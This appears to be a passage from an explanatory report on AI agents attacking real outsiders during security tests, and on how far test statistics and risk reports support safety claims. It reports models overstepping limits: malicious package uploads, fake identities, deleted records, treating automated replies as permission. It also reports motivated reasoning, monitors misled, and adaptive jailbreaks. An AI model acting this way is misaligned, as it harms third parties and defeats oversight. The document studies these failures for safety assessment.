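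Each replay began when the attack was nearly ready, so the replays measure whether a model will abandon an attack, not whether it will start one. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. But all except Mythos 5 had inherited a plan that another model had written, so some may have been carrying on in the role they were given, as models may have done in the Institute's earlier tests with half-finished sabotage.

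When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. It pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that rewarding models for finishing tasks during training may have encouraged it, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

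The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence against Mythos 5 than it looks, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real and would have found it harder to spot a poor argument for that conclusion. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, which makes simple incompetence an unlikely explanation.

### Simulations with eight models

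The Institute also tested whether other models would start such an attack. It wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and ran eight models on them with their cyber classifiers off. The results from October are below.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
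| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Given the stated reasons, GPT-5.5's zero is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. A model that holds back because an attack looks too difficult may go ahead when it becomes more skilled or finds an easier target. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

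The researchers had asked for scenarios likely to provoke attacks on outsiders, so Mythos 5's 60 per cent rate doesn't mean that it would attack them in most hacking tests. In the original incident, the model took unauthorised actions of any kind in only 21 per cent of runs.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often, and Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. But the newer models also far more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, so UK AISI can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from evaluation awareness.

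GPT-6 Astra raises a different problem because it often concluded that its environment was fake. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports the Institute's September tests, in which Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's system card gives a lower rate for Astra, about 12 per cent, from an earlier and less realistic version of the test.

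Astra attacked more often in the more realistic version of the simulation, which is evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it had seen through the simulation. The evidence is weak, since the two versions may have differed in other ways and Astra still wasn't fooled. In the October runs, it stated 89 per cent of the time that its tool results were fabricated. It was sometimes wrong about the details, and once called a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues add that attacking an outsider violates the rules of the exercise whether or not the outsider exists. That is true, but a model that breaks a rule in what it believes is a game is less worrying than one that breaks it against someone it believes is real.

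In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. No person was there to answer. The software always sent the same automatic reply, telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for approval. An aligned agent should ask when it is unsure of its limits, and a human operator would presumably have refused many of these requests.

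In the same ten scenarios, the most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 with one added sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. As with Mythos 5, an explicit limit worked much better than an implied one but didn't work every time.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

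In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that reported a fourth incident. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, but had missed some such transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

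A search more than 3,000 times as large found nothing worse, which is somewhat reassuring, though most of the added transcripts probably gave a model little opportunity to attack anyone. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and such reviewers can be misled. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because its reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. The wider search did catch that incident.

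All four incidents happened in challenges built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as in UK AISI's test. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, though UK AISI's did.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into systems near its target on the network. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after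 it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models kept repeating this. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

The main evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1 per cent during the incident.

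Part of that gap may have an innocent explanation, because the fresh copies had not seen the prompt's false assurance that there was no internet access. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added evidence that the system was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it pursued the outside target in about 45 per cent of replays with or without that evidence.

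Anthropic concluded that the models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness. This conclusion is best supported for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, the model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. This may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point. But when Anthropic gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. For this model, at least, some of the harm came from having no way to leave the exercise.

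Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also failed to find a single cause in their training.

### Where the two investigations differ

UK AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5's central fault was interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they tested.

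Agents in the Institute's incidents did some things that Anthropic did not find in its own. They reused one another's accounts, and Mythos 5 rewrote its public record to look innocent. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's later description of the fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty". The model deceived the maintainer but not, as far as either investigation shows, its testers, a distinction that matters for oversight.

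The investigations also seem to disagree about whether Mythos 5 stops when told the truth. In UK AISI's replays, 16 corrections made no difference. In Anthropic's replays, one unambiguous line stating that the system was live on the public internet always stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

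Timing probably explains much of this. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to the attack. UK AISI put its corrections in a summary of earlier work, when the attack was nearly ready. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. A limit stated once, at the start of a job lasting many hours, may therefore give much less protection than a short test would suggest.

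Estimates for newer models differ even more. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. UK AISI's rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1 and 0.3 per cent. Anthropic's challenge had no solution within its stated limits, which probably made the models more likely to break them, and the two tests counted different actions. The tests support the same ranking of the models, but neither provides a rate that would hold in other settings.

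XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates the disagreement between Anthropic and the Institute about why newer models behaved better. It presents Anthropic as crediting better training and the Institute as crediting the models' awareness of being tested. In its September assessment, Anthropic offered better training as a hypothesis, and supported it by showing that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The Institute says only that it can't rule out awareness of being tested. Both could have contributed, and Anthropic's experiment measured how models reason about evidence, which may not predict how often they attack.

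### Conduct outside security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) suggests that a milder form of recklessness is more widespread, appearing even when nobody has told a model to hack. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

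The cases Anthropic describes in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary (2026). In most of them, the model couldn't finish the task as instructed and worked around the restriction when it should have stopped, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases, but notes that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

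Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. It withheld details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't verify much of that judgement. The cases show that a model can get round a barrier without being told to attack and with no attacker involved, but the list can't establish how often Claude behaves this way.

OpenAI's published cases provide less evidence about ordinary work, because the best documented ones come from security tests. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, ran a challenge in which a configuration error gave the models internet access and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. One model exploited the real website and used credentials it found. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. This may be right, since the testers had told the models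 they had no internet access. But Anthropic at first accepted a similar explanation for its own models and later changed its mind, and OpenAI's account includes no replays that would test whether its model made this mistake.

By September, OpenAI had also published notices on incidents involving Hugging Face, DSEwiki and RubyGems, along with nine misalignment reports, according to the references in UK AISI's October report. The number of published cases depends on how hard a company looks and how much it discloses, so it is a poor way to compare companies. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, about 0.06 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's replies received a serious flag. These replays are a better guide to the model's behaviour in everyday work than the number of published cases.

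### Which configurations match what customers use

None of the hacking incidents involved a configuration that an ordinary customer could buy. UK AISI says the models it tested were not commercially available in that form. Of the four models in Anthropic's incidents, one was an early version and another was an internal research model. The Astra simulations used a model that OpenAI later released, but with its cyber classifiers off, because the Institute wanted to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it.

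Guardrails would probably have stopped most of these attacks. Anthropic later checked its three main incidents and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked all three, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. However, Anthropic was testing its own products on only a few cases. The tests also show that most of the protection would have come from the software around the model.

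The October cases resemble customer use much more closely, since they involved routine tasks on the live web. Cyber classifiers may be less useful in such cases, because submitting a form or following a shortened link doesn't look much like hacking. Customers can also recreate some of the conditions that made the security tests go wrong. For example, a firm might leave an agent working overnight with a vague description of what it may access and an automatic reply to every question. That agent would be in much the same position as Astra was when it asked for permission and nobody was there to refuse.

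## How much a result says about attacks and deployments not tested

A firm that runs its own email assistant will rarely find a published test of exactly that assistant. It has to infer how the assistant would handle untried attacks from tests of other deployments, or from a limited number of attacks on its own. Statistics can help estimate the underlying success rate from a sample of attempts. They are much less help in predicting the results of new attacks or applying results from one deployment to another, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random and deployments keep changing.

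### What a clean test rules out

If every attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no successes can work out how large p would have to be to make such a clean run surprising. The usual cut-off for "surprising" is 5 per cent, so they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For n above about 30, the answer is very close to 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.)

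For the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code in Trajectory Labs' test, this upper limit is 3/720, or about 0.4 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a test like this would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. The limit is not the best estimate of the true rate.

However, Trajectory Labs got to 720 by running 72 scenarios ten times each. If an agent that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the repeats add nothing, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4 per cent. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians adjust for this kind of repetition with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if repeats of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if the repeats always agree:

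effective number of trials = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the test is equivalent to about 379 independent trials and the limit is 0.8 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, it is equivalent to about 131 and the limit is 2.3 per cent. We can't estimate ρ from a test in which no attack succeeded, because every run ended the same way. Many of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol did succeed, so Trajectory Labs could get a rough idea of ρ by checking whether those successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. Without that information, a cautious buyer should use 4 per cent as the limit.

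The limit also assumes that the testers notice every success. If they catch only a share s of successes, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). UK AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios gave a limit of about 1 per cent, which would be about 2 per cent if the grader caught only half of the sabotage.

Even a huge sample doesn't help if it is drawn from the wrong population. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for hacking incidents, but transcripts that gave Claude no chance to attack anyone shouldn't count as trials. The rule of three would put the rate of undiscovered severe cases below one in 160 million only if every transcript counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier, smaller search missed an incident because it had left out the relevant transcripts. No calculation based on that search could have revealed the incident.

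Small samples leave the success rate uncertain even when attacks succeed. The outside researcher who hijacked Claude Code reported success rates of 60 to 80 per cent in samples of five runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent for three successes in five, and from about 28 to 99 per cent for four in five. Five runs are too few to distinguish an attack that works one time in three from one that works nine times in ten. They do rule out a rate close to zero, and that matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the product.

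### When an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 4 per cent per attempt, that chance is above 99.9 per cent. Trajectory Labs' clean test is compatible with both rates, so it doesn't rule out that an attacker who keeps trying would usually succeed.

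Because real attempts are not independent, the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when some targets are much harder to break than others. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without guardrails, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, attackers would have broken nearly 80 per cent of the cases within eight attempts and practically all of them within 200. They actually broke 78.6 per cent within 200.

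At the extremes, an attack success rate of 0.4 per cent could mean that attacks succeed once in 250 attempts on every scenario, or that they always succeed on one scenario in 250 and never on the others. In the first case, an attacker who makes 200 attempts on one scenario has a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In the second, the chance is still 0.4 per cent for a scenario chosen at random, and further attempts help only if the attacker moves to another target.

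The formula understates the danger when the attacker learns from failure, like the researcher who kept rewording his instructions until Ash complied. But a defender can learn too. A firm might block a sender after the tenth strange email, and an agent with memory might recognise someone who has already tried to trick it.

Successes against different firms aren't independent either. If a thousand firms use the same assistant with the same settings, an attack that works on one will probably work on many of the others because it exploits a flaw they share.

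### Attackers who don't draw from the tested pool

Even if the testers sampled attacks independently, the 3/n limit would apply only to the average success rate across the pool of attacks they drew from. Security teams worry most about an adaptive attacker, who looks for the best attack available, inside that pool or outside it. The best attack can succeed far more often than the average.

If the email assistant always obeyed one hostile email in a million and ignored the rest, a test with 720 randomly chosen hostile emails would almost certainly find no successful attack. Its upper limit of 0.4 per cent on the success rate of such emails would be correct, but an attacker who found one of the emails that work could still succeed every time by sending it. Testing more random emails would lower the limit without making the emails that work any harder to find by a deliberate search.

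MetaSecAlign's developers reported that 2 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues later reached 96 per cent with adaptive attacks. The first figure may well have been accurate for the attacks the developers used.

Testers could get a limit that covers adaptive attackers by sampling the attackers themselves. If 20 independent red teams each spent a month on the assistant and all failed, the upper limit on the share of similar teams that would succeed in a month would be about 14 per cent. (The shortcut of 3/n gives 15, which is slightly too high for small n.) This would be an expensive way to learn something fairly modest, and the limit wouldn't cover a more skilled team or the same teams with a year.

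Sampling works better for unprompted misbehaviour than for attacks, because ordinary users aren't looking for a task that will make the agent fail. A developer who draws test cases from real work can reasonably apply the 3/n limit to similar work, provided the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Scale is still a problem, because a popular model handles far more requests than anyone can test.

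### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers who rely on counting alone need about three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs far fewer trials.

Their method works because a language model's output is partly random. A request that the model refuses today may still have a one in a thousand chance of getting a harmful answer, or one in a billion. The researchers, from Anthropic, Mila and UC Berkeley, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, or estimate it by sending the same request many times. This lets them measure how close a failed attack came to succeeding, whereas an ordinary test records only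 that it failed.

The researchers then study how the highest of these probabilities grow as the sample gets larger. They convert each probability into a score and use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with record floods:

score = −log(−log p)

log(1/n) = a × score + b

In the second equation, the score is the one that only one request in n reaches. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend the line to a larger n. They can then use a sample of 1,000 requests to forecast the score of the most dangerous request among 100,000.

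They also forecast the chance that at least one of n different requests gets a harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the persistence formula with a separate probability for each request. The result can be high even if each request is unlikely to succeed. With 10,000 requests that each have a 0.01 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

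Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

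A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which nobody was trying to misuse the model. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as ones for a sales or medical assistant, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They focused on samples in which no instructions made the bad answer more likely than not, and used these to forecast how often instructions that did would appear in a larger set. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more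 than 10,000 for the simpler method.

A forecast that is off by a factor of 11 is acceptable if it is one in a billion and the developer can tolerate one in a million, but it is not much use if the two numbers are close. The results also come from multiple-choice answers, which may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

The method would be harder to apply to agents. A computer can calculate the probability of a short answer in one step, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before it does harm, so the tester might have to rerun the whole task many times to estimate one elicitation probability. The results would also have to include some near misses. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks provide no scores to fit a line to unless somebody measures how close each one came to succeeding.

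The forecasts cover increases in the number of requests, up to about a thousandfold in these experiments. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the kind of request or attackers who adapt to the model. No one has seriously tested either this method or OpenAI's replays of old conversations by trying to prove it wrong.

### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

One successful attack proves that the tested deployment has a weakness, provided that the judges scored it correctly. Later failed attacks don't disprove this, although a repair can make the finding out of date. If every attack in a test fails, an attack that the testers never thought of could still succeed.

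A clean test is still worth something, and how much depends on whether the testers would have found a weakness if there had been one. Take a firm that considers it equally likely that its assistant does or doesn't have a serious weakness. It hires a red team that would find such a weakness 60 per cent of the time, and the team finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the weakness exists falls from 50 per cent to

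(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29 per cent

If the team would have found the weakness only 10 per cent of the time, the chance that the weakness exists falls only to 47 per cent. Both teams would report no successful attacks, but the second team's report should barely change the firm's estimate.

Testers can make a clean result more convincing by showing that their attacks work against some agent. Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, so they could clearly hijack a capable agent. The evidence would have been stronger if Trajectory Labs had also deliberately weakened Claude Code and shown that the attacks exposed the fault.

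A successful attack doesn't show how common the weakness is or whether other deployments share it. Block's poisoned recipe worked partly because goose hid the recipe's instructions, and it might have failed against an agent that displayed them.

### What has to stay the same

A result applies to another deployment only if the conditions that produced it also hold there. The tests described so far show that a single change can make a large difference.

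| Condition | An example of how much it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | 45% of a set of proven attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Instructions | One added sentence about scope cut GPT-6 Astra's most serious attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 |
| Tools | Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts worked through a graphical interface |
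| Guardrails | Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6% |
| Users | Paid testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and 5% after 50 or more requests |
| Attacker's effort | Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks at 150 queries, and 66% at the largest budget |

An agent's permissions mostly determine how much damage it can do if it is hijacked. An assistant that can only read an inbox may obey a hidden instruction as readily as one that can also send messages, but it can't email a file to a stranger.

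Some test results still apply after a deployment changes. If a firm tests its assistant, finds no problems and then removes its ability to write to outside addresses, the clean result should still hold, though there is some risk that the agent will look for a way round the new restriction, as several models have done. If the firm adds a tool instead, the clean result doesn't cover what the agent might do with it. A successful attack will probably still work after a tool is added, but a new restriction might block it.

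A developer can help by stating in advance which changes its conclusions are meant to cover. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage its own work or its customers' work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and that this conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. Readers could then check whether a new model fell within that scope, but they would still be relying on a prediction about models that nobody had tested.

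### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this kind of inference much further, concluding from tests, monitoring and experience with particular models that catastrophic harm from their misalignment is unlikely. Anthropic rated that risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document.

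Much of the argument concerns failures that testers haven't seen. Anthropic distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from the "context-dependent" kind, which appears only in certain situations. It considers severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. It says each line alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

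Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but a much weaker one if a single mistake could undermine several of them. For example, if models recognised tests and behaved well in them, both the current alignment results and the favourable impression left by earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument may underestimate evaluation awareness, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

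*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, as Anthropic had said. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

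A model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whether or not it is aligned and whoever is attacking it. Evidence of limited skill therefore applies to many untested situations more easily than evidence of good behaviour does. However, evidence of limited skill may not apply to the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is probably their most serious criticism, because an assessment that would produce a rating of "low" whether the true risk was low or high provides almost no information. A weak red team's clean report is worth little for the same reason. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report also led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

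Limited capability is becoming a weaker reason to think that models are safe. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought it likely that the model could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A model that crosses a warning threshold isn't necessarily able to cause a catastrophe, but crossing it suggests that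 the argument from limited capability may not hold much longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers say they made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions. The published text is critical enough that the veto seems unlikely to have softened it much.

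Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work before this arrangement and did not have that access. Evaluators with it could plant known failures among the records Anthropic monitors and count how many the company catches. That count would help outsiders judge how much to conclude when the monitoring finds nothing.
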